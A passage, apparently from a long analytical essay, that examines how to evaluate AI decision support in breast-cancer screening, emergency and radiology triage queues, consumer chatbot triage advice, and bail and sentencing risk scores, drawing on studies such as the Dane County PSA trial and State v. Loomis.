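The average needs to hold for important groups of women. Gommers and colleagues found the gain in sensitivity across ages and levels of breast density. They also found it for invasive cancers, but not for in-situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue. The health service should also review the interval cancers among women whose scans only one radiologist read. If many of these cases share a feature, the service could go back to two readers for women with that feature without abandoning the programme.

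### Replacing the second reader

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* reports the results of replacing the second of two human readers with Google's software on past scans of 45,602 women from two London centres. Pairs of readers carried out the arbitration, so the results reflect how people responded to the software's advice.

On average, the two arrangements performed almost equally. With two human readers, the final decision was to recall 48.0% of the women whose cancer was found within 39 months, compared with 49.2% with the software. Specificity was 96.5% with two human readers and 96.8% with the software. The software would have reduced the number of human readings by 46%, even after allowing for scans it couldn't process, but it would have raised the share of women whose scans went to arbitration from 7.6% to 11.6%.

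The results before arbitration show a larger difference. For a woman with cancer, at least one reader was right if either of them flagged her scan:

| Women with cancer | Two human readers | One human reader and the software |
|---|---|---|
| At least one reader flagged the scan | 55.7% | 65.4% |
| Recalled after arbitration | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Shortfall (percentage points) | 7.7 | 16.2 |

The software increased the number of women with cancer whose scans were flagged, but arbitration removed nearly all of this advantage. Arbitrators did not recall twice as many of the flagged women with cancer as when two humans read the scans. They still recalled slightly more women with cancer in total, so this doesn't mean that the women were worse off. A health service hoping to find cancers earlier should therefore work on arbitration before it buys more sensitive software.

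Arbitrators also have to protect healthy women from needless recalls. They overruled 93 of the software's correct flags and 2,307 of its 3,124 false alarms. Accepting every flag would have meant recalling about 25 more healthy women for each additional woman with cancer.

Some of the software's correct flags were right by luck. Experts had recorded the cancer's location for 84 of the 93 women, and for 36 of those 84 the software had not marked that location. An arbitrator who looked at the marked area and found nothing suspicious had a good reason to overrule the flag. Across all the women whose cancer appeared between screenings, the software flagged 27% but marked the right place in only 16%. An evaluator can remove much of this luck from the case-level benchmark by counting a flag as right only if it marks the cancer's location.

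Some groups can also do worse when the average difference is near zero. On images from Siemens machines, the share of cancers found was 5.7 percentage points lower in the arrangement with the software than in the one with two human readers. Only 35 women with cancer had such images, so this could be chance. A plausible cause is that Siemens images made up 0.9% of the software's training data, while Siemens makes about 16% of the machines in the national programme. A health service could keep two human readers for Siemens images until it has more evidence.

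A second reader is most useful when the two readers make different errors, and how they were trained can affect whether they do. *Tool and tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which 576 medical novices learned to diagnose lung cancer from CT scans. Those who had AI help during training became more accurate, even when they later worked without it. But their errors overlapped more than those of novices who had the AI only while doing the task. If a hospital trains all its readers with the software that will also serve as their second reader, they may become more accurate individually but less able to correct each other or the software.

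### When the radiologist and the software disagree about one patient

Once a programme is running, a radiologist can't use its average results to decide what to do about a woman who seems healthy but whose scan the software has flagged. The radiologist needs reasons that apply to her scan. In the British study, three-quarters of the women with cancer whose flags arbitrators overruled had earlier mammograms, which the readers could see and the software did not use. Earlier images matter because a suspicious area that has looked the same for years is often harmless. But the readers saw no confidence score from the software, which made its flags harder to judge.

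*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes a procedure for handling disagreements between radiologists and AI. Two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's opinion, and a third settles any disagreement between them. If they decide not to recall a woman but the AI would have recalled her, two or three senior readers look again at the areas the AI marked. They recall women with visible suspicious findings or subtle changes that might be cancer. A correct AI flag can therefore still change the decision, and the hospital has separate human and AI opinions to compare once the outcome is known.

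The senior readers can choose a course between immediate recall and a three-year wait for the next scan. In the British study, arbitrators cleared about 2,400 women whom the software had flagged, and 93 of them, or 3.9%, were found to have cancer within 39 months. That is more than twice the 1.6% rate among all women in the study, but far below the 20% rate among women recalled when the software was used. A woman with a 4% risk may not need an immediate recall, but she has good reason not to wait three years. The researchers mention earlier follow-up and additional imaging as possible uses of the software, and either would give the hospital another chance to find a cancer that its readers could not yet see.

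## Medical triage

In triage, patients compete for the same doctors' time, so moving one forward moves others back.

Under-triage means rating a patient as less urgent than they are, and it can delay treatment that would have saved a life. Over-triage means rating a patient as more urgent than they are, which rarely does that patient much harm but makes other patients wait longer.

### A queue of 20 scans

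Suppose 20 scans are waiting for one radiologist, who needs 10 minutes for each. Two of them show an urgent condition, but nobody knows which. If the radiologist reads them in order of arrival, the first scan is read immediately and the last waits 190 minutes, so an urgent scan waits 95 minutes on average. Suppose an AI system then moves three scans to the front, one urgent and two not urgent.

| | Average wait in arrival order (minutes) | Average wait with AI (minutes) |
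|---|---|---|
| Urgent scan that the AI flags | 95 | 10 |
| Urgent scan that the AI misses | 95 | 110 |
| Both urgent scans | 95 | 60 |
| All 20 scans | 95 | 95 |

If each of the 20 scans takes 10 minutes to read, the average wait is the same in any order. Changing the order shortens some patients' waits by lengthening others', so no order can be better for every patient. A standard that required every patient to benefit would forbid triage.

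The case-level benchmark fails for waiting times for the same reason. If a nurse would see patient A first and an AI system would put patient B first, the best available wait for each patient is zero. No department could see both patients first, even with perfect hindsight, so a hospital has to judge waits across the whole queue. The benchmark still works for urgency ratings, since rating one patient correctly doesn't stop anyone from rating the next one correctly.

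The AI shortens the average wait for urgent patients only if it flags a larger share of urgent scans than of all scans. In the example, it flags half of the urgent scans and 15% of all scans. If it flagged ten harmless scans along with the one urgent scan, the flagged urgent scan would wait 50 minutes on average and the missed one 150 minutes. The average for the two would be 100 minutes, which is longer than in arrival order.

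The mean delay is a good summary if every minute of delay does the same harm, but some treatments work only before a deadline. Suppose a patient must be seen within 100 minutes. If scans are read in arrival order, each urgent scan has a 45% chance of missing the deadline. If the AI flags three scans, the urgent scan among them always meets the deadline, but the urgent scan that the AI fails to flag has a 53% chance of being late.

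### How the US regulator's scientists model imaging software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared more than 87 AI systems that move suspicious scans up a radiologist's list. FDA scientists have built mathematical models of how these systems affect waiting times.

Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, model a clinic where scans arrive at random and the radiologist interrupts an ordinary scan whenever a flagged one comes in. The average wait for patients who have the condition is

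Se × W₊ + (1 − Se) × W₋

where Se is the software's sensitivity, W₊ is the average wait for flagged scans and W₋ is the average wait for the rest. In their main example, 10% of patients have the condition, the software has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 89%, and one radiologist takes 10 minutes per scan on average. The next table applies the model to a busy clinic, where scans arrive at 80% of the rate at which the radiologist can read them.

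| | Average wait (minutes) |
|---|---|
| Everyone, without the software | 40 |
| Flagged patients | 2 |
| Patients not flagged | 49 |
| All patients with the condition, flagged or missed | 4 |

The software saves patients with the condition about 36 minutes on average, but the one in 20 whom it misses waits about nine minutes longer than without it. In a quiet clinic the saving is only a few minutes, because there is hardly any queue to jump. (The paper's text puts the saving in the busy clinic at about an hour, but its summary plot shows 36 minutes, and the whole wait without the software is only 40.)

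Thompson and colleagues also cite evidence that for every 15 minutes sooner that doctors treat a certain kind of stroke, 3.9% of patients end up with less disability. If the benefit is proportional to the time saved, about nine of every 95 stroke patients whom the software flags would have less disability, while about one in 40 of the patients it misses would be worse off because of the delay. These averages are a strong argument for the software.

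But the calculation leaves out patients with other urgent conditions. Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, added them to the model. They simulated a queue of brain scans from patients with one of three conditions, which they ranked by urgency for the purpose of the demonstration:

1. a blocked large artery
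2. subarachnoid haemorrhage, which is bleeding around the brain
3. subdural haemorrhage, which is bleeding beneath the brain's outer membrane

The simulated clinic had software for the first and third conditions but not for the second, subarachnoid haemorrhage. Patients with the first and third conditions waited less, but patients with subarachnoid haemorrhage waited considerably longer, even though they ranked ahead of patients with subdural haemorrhage. An evaluation limited to the patients the software was designed to find would have recorded only benefits.

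Over-triage made the trade-off worse. When only the software for blocked arteries was in use, it saved the most time at a false-positive rate of about 20%. At that rate, the delay for patients with subdural haemorrhage was less than about 15 minutes. At higher rates, the software saved less time and the delay grew to about 50 minutes.

Mastrianni and colleagues call AI triage devices "double-edged swords" and want evaluations to include patients outside the target group. Their results come from simulations with one radiologist, and they don't yet have clinical data on several devices used on the same queue.

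### Time saved in hospitals

Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, tested the single-condition model against records from a US academic hospital that had introduced software to detect blood clots in the lungs. They compared how long patients with a clot waited for a first report before and after the change, using 11,252 CT scans of patients with and without clots.

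| | Before (minutes) | After (minutes) | Time saved (95% confidence interval) | Saving the model predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working hours | 68.9 | 46.7 | 22.2 (5.9 to 38.6) | 29.6 |
| Nights, weekends and holidays | 44.8 | 42.0 | 2.8 (−11.1 to 16.7) | 2.1 |

As the model predicts, the software helped most when the department was busiest. But a before-and-after comparison can't rule out the effects of other changes at the hospital, and the researchers had to drop about a third of the original scans because their recorded times were impossible.

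The averages also combine patients the software flagged and patients it missed. The software's reported sensitivity is 90.6%, so it may have missed about 100 of the 1,060 patients with clots in the later period. Those patients could have waited longer than before even though the average improved. The comparison excludes patients without a clot, some of whom may have had another emergency.

Earlier studies of similar software had mixed results. Thompson and colleagues list one that found a significant saving of 12 minutes, one that found a non-significant saving of 7 minutes, and others whose results ranged from no significant change to a very large improvement. How a hospital uses the software may explain part of the variation. Health Imaging reports on a Texas hospital where pop-up alerts about possible brain bleeds had no effect on waits, while re-ordering the radiologists' lists cut them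 from 15.75 to 12.01 minutes per scan. If the benefit comes from re-ordering, other patients wait longer.

The FDA's rules for radiological triage software deal more with the patients who move up the queue than with those who move down. In an order first issued in 2018, the FDA (2020) put this software in its middle risk class and set special conditions for it. According to the rule, reproduced in FindLaw's *Radiological computer aided triage and notification software*, manufacturers must summarise their tests of accuracy and of "triage effectiveness", with results broken down by factors such as disease stage and imaging equipment. The rule's example of effectiveness is that prioritised images are reviewed sooner. Under the rules as published by Innolitics, the usual standard of care remains the default for all cases. A radiologist should therefore still read every scan, but this doesn't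 limit how long an unflagged scan waits.

For at least one category of triage device, accuracy can be used in place of measured time as evidence of effectiveness. The FDA describes effective triage in this category as based on high sensitivity and specificity, with an AUC above 95%. The AUC is how often the software scores a patient with the condition higher than one without it. But in the 2023 model, software with the same accuracy saves a few minutes in one clinic and 36 minutes in another. To know what it would gain, a hospital needs an estimate based on its own workload, including the delays for other patients.

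### Nurses and AI support in emergency departments

Nurses in US emergency departments commonly rate patients on the five-level Emergency Severity Index. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, examined 5,315,176 adult visits to 21 hospitals between 2016 and 2020. They estimate that about a third of the ratings were wrong. Nurses using the index identified only 66% of critically ill patients, so any comparison with AI support has to account for the many emergencies that nurses already miss.

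Published under-triage rates can differ widely because researchers divide by different totals. In *The Diagnostic Evaluation of the SINEH Cardiopulmonary Triage Scale*, a study of 145 patients with chest pain or breathlessness, the Emergency Severity Index under-triaged 1.3% of patients and over-triaged 65.5%, while a newer scale under-triaged 4.1% and over-triaged 25.5%. These are percentages of all patients. Among the roughly 44 who went to a critical care unit, the index under-triaged about 5% and the newer scale 14%, a difference too small to rule out chance in a study of this size. Hospitals should ask for the rate among critical care patients, because adding patients with minor complaints makes the rate among all patients look better.

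A hospital can add AI support by treating a patient as urgent if either the nurse or the software flags them. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients are critically ill. The nurse identifies 66% of them, as in the large US study, and the software identifies 90%. Each also wrongly flags 10% of the other patients, and their errors are unrelated.

| Patients rated urgent | Nurse alone | Software alone | Either one |
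|---|---|---|---|
| Critically ill | 33 | 45 | 48 |
| Others | 95 | 95 | 181 |
| Total | 128 | 140 | 229 |

For critically ill patients, this rule always meets the case-level benchmark, because nobody gets a low rating if the nurse or the software gave a high one. For everyone else, it always uses the worse of the two ratings. The urgent group grows from 128 to 229, so the 33 critically ill patients whom the nurse would have identified anyway now share the front of the queue with about 100 more people. Some of those 33 may wait longer because of the software, even though their ratings are correct, and a record of right and wrong ratings wouldn't show this harm.

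The effects of AI support in an emergency department have to be measured there, using waits and outcomes as well as ratings. Results from primary care give only a rough indication. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* reviews studies in which under-triage ranged from 2% to 17.2% and over-triage from 8% to 29%. Some of the variation comes from definitions, since the study with the lowest under-triage rate may have counted only cases that could cause harm.

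None of the studies in the review reported a serious adverse event due to AI triage, but they were small for detecting such events. The highest under-triage rate came from 877 assessments, and even 877 assessments without a serious adverse event would be compatible with a rate of about 1 in 300. Patients also don't always follow the advice. In one study, 53% of patients whom the tool rated as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours.

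### Chatbots that advise on urgency

Consumer chatbots tell patients how urgently they need care without a nurse reviewing the advice. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it on 30 invented cases. They wrote two versions of each case, one with symptoms only and one that added findings such as laboratory results. They also varied details such as the patient's race and sex and whether relatives or friends played down the symptoms, which produced 960 responses. Three doctors decided how urgent each case was.

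In the result that drew the most attention, ChatGPT Health under-triaged emergencies in 33 of 64 responses (51.6%), recommending a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours instead of the emergency department. But all 64 responses concerned just two scenarios: a worsening asthma attack, which accounted for 28 of the 33 errors, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. In a further test with four textbook emergencies, including stroke and a severe allergic reaction, the chatbot made no under-triage errors in 128 responses.

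Pooling the two tests gives an under-triage rate of 17%, but neither 17% nor 52% measures how often the chatbot fails real patients, because that depends on which emergencies its users have. The single cases are more informative than the average. In the asthma case, the chatbot mentioned raised carbon dioxide as an early warning sign in its explanation, but then treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the system recognises classic emergencies but fails when urgency depends on how an illness is progressing.

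An average would hide another failure. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, a crisis helpline banner appeared in all 16 responses when the description contained only symptoms, but in none of 16 when it also included normal test results.

The chatbot over-triaged the patient in 64.8% of its responses to non-urgent cases, mostly by recommending a routine appointment. It sent none of these patients to an emergency department, so these errors would add to demand for appointments but not emergency queues.

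*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that the design of the test affected its results. The chatbot had to choose one of four letters and was told not to ask clarifying questions, whereas in ordinary use it could ask how the patient's breathing had changed. The paper also reports that, in models whose workings are public, internal signals linked to medical content were active while the models processed the case description but not when they chose a letter.

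Ramaswamy and colleagues accept that forcing a single choice rules out advice with caveats, but they argue that their test was, if anything, easy, because real users leave out symptoms and misapply correct advice. Both points are plausible. The first suggests that the test overstated the error rate, and the second that it understated it, so only a study of real conversations could establish the actual rate.

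Later tests of general-purpose chatbots found lower rates of under-triage. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* used questions about breathing and lung problems and examined 50 high-risk responses from each system. It found under-triage in 8% of responses from ChatGPT-5.5, 16% from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% from Grok 4.1. *Large language models for late-life depression* found under-triage rates ranging from 10.0% for ChatGPT to 22.2% for Doubao, a Chinese chatbot. These tests used different cases and products, so they don't show that ChatGPT Health has improved.

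The mix of cases can also make a chatbot that is merely cautious look better than it is. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* reports that six models were right 89.11% of the time. Half of its 50 cases needed the emergency department, so a system that sent everyone there would have been right half the time and would never have under-triaged anyone.

Giving chatbots more medical data may not solve the problem. OpenAI has since announced a space in ChatGPT for sharing medical records, CBS News reports. In the test of ChatGPT Health, adding objective findings reduced over-triage of non-urgent cases from 95.3% to 34.4%. Under-triage of emergencies went from 46.9% to 56.2%, a difference that could be due to chance.

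Tests on written cases also don't show what patients would have done without the chatbot. Suppose 70 out of 100 people with an emergency would go to hospital on their own, and the chatbot gives the right advice to 90% of those 70 and 90% of the other 30. If everyone follows the advice, 90 people go instead of 70. The chatbot helps 27 people, but 7 who would have gone on their own stay home because of its advice and suffer counterfactual harm.

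### A mixed standard for triage

A hospital should judge a triage system first by average waits and outcomes for the whole queue, because seeing one patient sooner always makes others wait longer. These averages have to include patients with conditions the software doesn't look for, and should give more weight to more harmful delays.

Average results could be good even if more emergencies were missed, so the hospital also needs a strict limit on the share of emergencies missed. Nurses already miss many critically ill patients, so a sensible starting limit is that AI support must not increase the share missed for any major condition. The hospital can tighten this limit as its results improve. The limit protects patients only as a group, but the hospital can also guarantee each patient a maximum extra wait. In the queue of 20 scans, letting no more than three others overtake any scan would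 keep every patient's extra wait to 30 minutes, however badly the software performed. If many real emergencies arrive on one day and a scan has already been overtaken three times, the hospital should call in another radiologist rather than delay an emergency.

Finally, somebody should check again on patients whom the software didn't flag. In an emergency department, a nurse could measure their breathing and blood pressure again after a set time, which might reveal an illness that looked mild at first. In the queue of 20 scans, the radiologist could read the three flagged scans and then glance at each of the other 17 for one minute. If the glance always revealed the missed urgent scan, that patient would wait about 39 minutes on average instead of 110, and the other 16 patients would wait about 22 minutes longer. Before asking them to wait longer, the hospital would have to check how many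 missed emergencies a quick glance finds.

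## Bail and sentencing decisions

Nobody finds out when a judge jails someone who would have caused no trouble before trial, whereas doctors usually find out when a triage system misses an emergency, because the patient gets worse.

A judge's decision to jail or release a defendant determines which outcomes anyone can observe, which researchers call the selective labels problem. Assuming that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same age and criminal record may not solve it. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) point out in *Man and Machine*, a judge may have jailed them because of something the records leave out, such as a gang tattoo or a lack of remorse.

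The judge's unaided decision is often missing too, because courts don't usually ask judges to record one before they see the score. The clinicians in Campagner and colleagues' datasets did record their unaided decisions first.

Even the recorded outcomes are unreliable, because the police never learn of many offences and arrests depend partly on where officers patrol. Whether a defendant came to court is a more dependable measure. At sentencing, judges also aim to punish and deter, so a sentence that departs from a risk score doesn't necessarily reflect a wrong prediction.

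### A randomized trial in Wisconsin

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a US tool that scores defendants on their risk of missing a court date, committing a new offence and committing a new violent offence. It uses their age and criminal history, but not their race or gender. A fixed formula then combines the scores with local considerations to recommend either cash bail, which the defendant must pay to go free, or a signature bond, which requires no payment.

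Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, tested the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin. The trial had four steps:

1. For each of 1,891 first-arrest cases, the researchers decided at random, with even odds, whether the judge would see the PSA's scores and recommendation.
2. They calculated the recommendation for every case, including those where the judge didn't see it.
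3. The judge chose a signature bond or cash bail.
4. The researchers recorded whether the defendant missed court or was arrested again.

Defendants didn't know whether the judge had seen the PSA, so it could affect their behaviour only through the judge's decision.

| | Judge without the PSA | Judge with the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and PSA both chose a signature bond | 510 (54.1%) | 543 (57.3%) |
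| Judge chose a signature bond, PSA cash bail | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| Judge chose cash bail, PSA a signature bond | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |
| Judge and PSA both chose cash bail | 149 (15.8%) | 173 (18.2%) |

The judge agreed with the PSA's recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often when shown it (standard error 2.0). But the judge gave a signature bond in about 75% of cases with or without the recommendation, so the PSA seems to have changed which defendants had to pay bail more than how many did.

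The researchers counted a signature bond as a mistake if the defendant committed a new offence, and cash bail as a mistake if the defendant would not have committed one on a signature bond. Nobody can observe the second kind of mistake, but randomization makes it possible to measure how the PSA changes its frequency, as an invented example with 1,000 defendants in each group shows.

| | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
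|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new offence | 160 | 155 |
| Signature bond, no new offence | 570 | 585 |
| Cash bail | 270 | 260 |

Because the groups are alike, each contains about the same number of people who would commit no offence if released on a signature bond. If that number is 750, the judge set needless bail for 180 of them without the PSA and 165 with it. If it is 800, the figures are 230 and 215. Either way, the PSA prevents 15 needless bail decisions. It also prevents five offences by people released on signature bonds, so the judge makes 20 fewer mistakes, but the number of remaining mistakes is unknown.

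In the real trial, the PSA made no statistically significant difference to either kind of mistake or to the total. Ben-Michael and colleagues call their estimates relatively precise. A rough calculation from the sample size gives a margin of error for the total of about seven percentage points either way, so the trial could have missed an improvement of a few points. The results are also interim and cover about 40% of the trial's cases.

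### The judge against the PSA alone

The trial had no group in which the PSA decided alone, so the researchers could only estimate a range for how well it would have done. The judge and the PSA can differ in accuracy only where they disagree. They disagreed in 284 cases in the group where the judge was not shown the PSA. The judge chose a signature bond in 195 of these, so the outcome is known. In the other 89, the judge chose cash bail, and nobody knows what the defendant would have done on a signature bond.

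Suppose 60 of the 195 committed a new offence (an invented figure). The PSA would have been right about those 60 and wrong about the other 135, which is 75 more mistakes than the judge made. On the other 89, the PSA would make 89 fewer mistakes than the judge if none of them would have offended, and 89 more if all of them would have. Overall, the PSA alone would make between 14 fewer mistakes than the judge and 164 more. The researchers narrowed the real range by using outcomes from similar defendants in the other half of the trial.

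One study found that following the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) alone would have led to needless bail substantially more often than the judge's decisions did, while the difference in missed offences was generally not significant. For non-white defendants, the PSA's total error rate was also significantly higher than the judge's.

The case-level benchmark has an even larger gap in its data. It counts a mistake only when the unaided judge and the PSA are both wrong. In 149 cases, or 15.8% of the group without the PSA, both chose cash bail, and nobody knows how many of those defendants needed it. The benchmark could therefore fall anywhere in a range almost 16 percentage points wide, even before allowing for sampling error. That range is too wide for a court to use the benchmark as a pass mark.

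### How much needless bail matters

So far, every mistake has counted equally, but someone who cares more about liberty than public safety may consider needless bail worse than a missed offence.

If needless bail is w times as bad as a missed offence, the PSA's total loss in the invented example exceeds the judge's by 46w − 60, even under the assumption most favourable to the PSA. The judge is therefore certainly better if w is above about 1.3. Below that, which is better depends on how the 89 defendants would have behaved. Whatever w is, we cannot show that the PSA is better, because those 89 might all have been dangerous.

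The real results follow the same pattern. For new offences, the evidence favoured the judge over the PSA alone if w was at least 1.78, and was inconclusive below that. Ben-Michael and colleagues' 2024 preprint reports thresholds of 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for violent offences. The violent-offence threshold is probably low because only 5% of defendants committed a violent offence, which makes most cash bail needless by that measure. But the evidence is still inconclusive for someone who thinks a violent offence is more than about three times as bad as needless bail.

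The evidence did not favour the PSA alone at any weight between 0.01 and 100. This is partly because of the missing outcomes, so it doesn't prove that a court concerned mainly with preventing crime should prefer the judge.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for when the judge should see the PSA. The best rule they found showed it only for defendants with a violence warning and relatively high scores on the other two risks. This rule would have reduced the judge's error rate by about one percentage point.

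### Sorting defendants by how they would behave

Cash bail may not prevent an offence, since some defendants pay it and commit one anyway. Ben-Michael and colleagues' analysis counts bail as correct for everyone who would offend on a signature bond, whether or not bail would stop them. An earlier analysis by some of the same researchers, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), takes both possible decisions into account. It uses principal stratification, which means sorting people by what they would do under each decision:

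| Type of defendant | On a signature bond | With cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | No offence | No offence |
| Preventable | Offence | No offence |
| Risky either way | Offence | Offence |
| Made worse by bail | No offence | Offence |

This comes closer to a case-level standard because the ideal decision depends on the type of defendant. Bail protects the public only from defendants whose offences it would prevent. It is needless for those who would not offend anyway, and harmful for those it makes more likely to offend, for instance because they lose a job while in jail.

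Nobody can observe a defendant's type, because each defendant gets only one decision. Researchers can estimate how common each type is if they assume that cash bail never causes an offence, which removes the last row. They also usually assume that, among defendants with the same recorded characteristics, the judge's choice is unrelated to how they would behave. Suppose that among such defendants, 30% of those on signature bonds offend and 10% of those with cash bail do. Then 10% are risky either way, 20% are preventable and 70% are safe.

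The assumption about the judge is hard to accept, since judges are supposed to notice things that the records miss. If the judge set bail for the defendants who seemed most dangerous in court, the true share of preventable cases would be above 20%. The 2025 analysis avoids both assumptions but no longer distinguishes preventable from unpreventable offences. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe both results as null, so on their reading the choice of method didn't change the main conclusion.

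### When judges override the score

Most courts haven't run a randomised trial, but many assign cases to judges at random, and some judges are more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants, of whom 180 offend, and a strict judge releases 700 of 1,000 similar defendants, of whom 90 offend. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict judge would, the extra 200 people account for the other 90 offenders, so 45% of them offended. We can therefore use the lenient judge's cases to estimate how often the people the strict judge jails would have offended if released, except for the 100 whom both judges would jail.

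Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, used differences between judges to study bail decisions that overrode an algorithm's recommendation. They found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in accuracy and fairness. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the study covered 62 judges, so only about six did better than the algorithm.

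The better judges seemed to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked. They were less likely to release defendants with aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of misconduct.

A court that wanted the best average result might let only the better judges override the algorithm. But it would have to identify them from past decisions, and some judges would look good by luck. Telling every judge which facts have and haven't justified past overrides would be more practical.

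Angelova and colleagues' results seem to conflict with those from Dane County, where the judge did better than the PSA at avoiding needless bail. The studies differed in location, tools and measures, and the Dane County trial wasn't designed to compare judges. If judges differ as much as Angelova and colleagues found, a trial in one county can't show whether a score would help judges elsewhere.

Judges also override scores at sentencing. According to *Judging Risk*, Virginia was the first state to include risk assessment in its sentencing guidelines, so that low-risk drug and property offenders could receive alternatives to prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges there changed their sentences in response to the scores, but with no detectable gain in public safety or fall in imprisonment. In an earlier version of the paper,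 judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Virginia's judges departed from the recommendations systematically. Offenders' age, marital status and employment were associated with more lenient departures, while Black offenders received longer sentences than the recommendations implied. Leniency towards employed offenders might reflect a legitimate aim that a reoffending score leaves out, whereas harsher treatment of Black offenders suggests bias. An evaluation that counted only reoffending would not distinguish between them.

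In simulations, strictly following the Virginia recommendations led to shorter sentences, less imprisonment and slightly more reoffending. Whether the overrides made sentencing worse therefore depends on how one weighs punishment against reoffending, a judgment similar to the one in the bail trial.

### Recommendations and blame

A judge who releases someone may face public anger if that person commits a serious crime. A needless detention is less visible as a mistake, because no one can observe what the detained person would have done if released. These missing outcomes make judges' decisions hard to evaluate and could also push judges towards detention.

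Two studies suggest that public pressure and official advice affect judges in ways other than improving their predictions. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases with and without an explicit recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Albright argues that a recommendation can change the consequences of a decision for the judge. For example, it might let the judge share the blame for a bad outcome.

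Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a competitive election, judges were much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. The judges soon returned to their usual decisions, and misconduct rates changed little. Greater agreement with an algorithm is therefore weak evidence that judges are making better use of it.

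### Consistency and attention to the case

Unlike an algorithm, judges may treat identical records differently. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues in which judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk of misconduct at nearly the same rate as those with a 48% risk. Judges gave too much weight to the current charge, releasing high-risk people accused of minor offences and treating low-risk people accused of serious ones as dangerous. In simulations, an algorithm could have reduced misconduct by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing misconduct.

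In the same study, even a model trained to imitate the judges, rather than to predict misconduct, did better than the judges. It had learned their usual reactions without their day-to-day inconsistency. Much of the difference between individual decisions and the general pattern was therefore noise, even if each judge believed they were responding to the particular defendant.

But a system can give consistent answers that are wrong. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, a language model several generations old, and set it to return the same answer each time it received the same case. Its decisions would have led to substantially more needless bail than the judge's in every group they examined. The test doesn't show how well current models would do, or how well any model would do with the full case file.

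Letting an algorithm decide some cases and judges decide the rest may capture some of the advantages of each. Rambachan (2024), which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also review, found that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Letting an algorithm decide the cases where those mistakes occurred gave better results than judges alone. Replacing judges in every case had mixed results, which depended on how much weight policymakers gave to each kind of error.

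### *State v. Loomis* and the individual sentence

Defendants can also object that a score treats them as members of a group. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin addressed this objection in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing from an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent.

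The report for Loomis's sentencing included scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, which rated him high-risk on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned the scores when ruling out probation, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history under supervision. His sentences included six years in prison.

He argued, among other things, that the score violated his right to an individual sentence because it relied on data about other people. The state's own guidance partly supported this complaint. A young, unemployed offender with an early first arrest and a history of failed supervision would score medium or high for violence even if they had never committed a violent offence.

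The court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use the scores. Judges may not use a score to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely in the community. They must also receive written warnings about the tool's limits. The court expected judges to set aside scores that don't fit the person, and cited guidance predicting that corrections staff would disagree with the tool in about 10% of cases.

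These limits protect individual judgement, but they also restrict how much good an accurate score can do, because a score can improve decisions only by changing some of them. The judge in Loomis's case said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. That helped to show that the score hadn't decided the sentence, but it also means that the score made no difference to it. Scores can still matter where the other evidence would support either of two sentences, but a judge who lets a score settle such a case comes close to doing what the court prohibited.

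The court also relied on the judge having other, independent reasons for the sentence. One of them was Loomis's history under supervision, but the COMPAS report also recorded that he had been returned to custody on parole at least five times. The judge's reasons and the tool's assessment therefore rested partly on the same evidence, so their agreement was weaker confirmation than it seemed.

A broader objection to the demand for individual judgement is that judges also generalize from other people, for example when they think that someone with repeated failures on parole will probably fail again. A judge's past cases are a smaller and less systematic sample than the tool's, and nobody can inspect how the judge weighs them. Judges may also consider less about each person than they believe. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite an experiment in which a rule using only two factors best accounted for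 the bail decisions of 75.5% of the participants.

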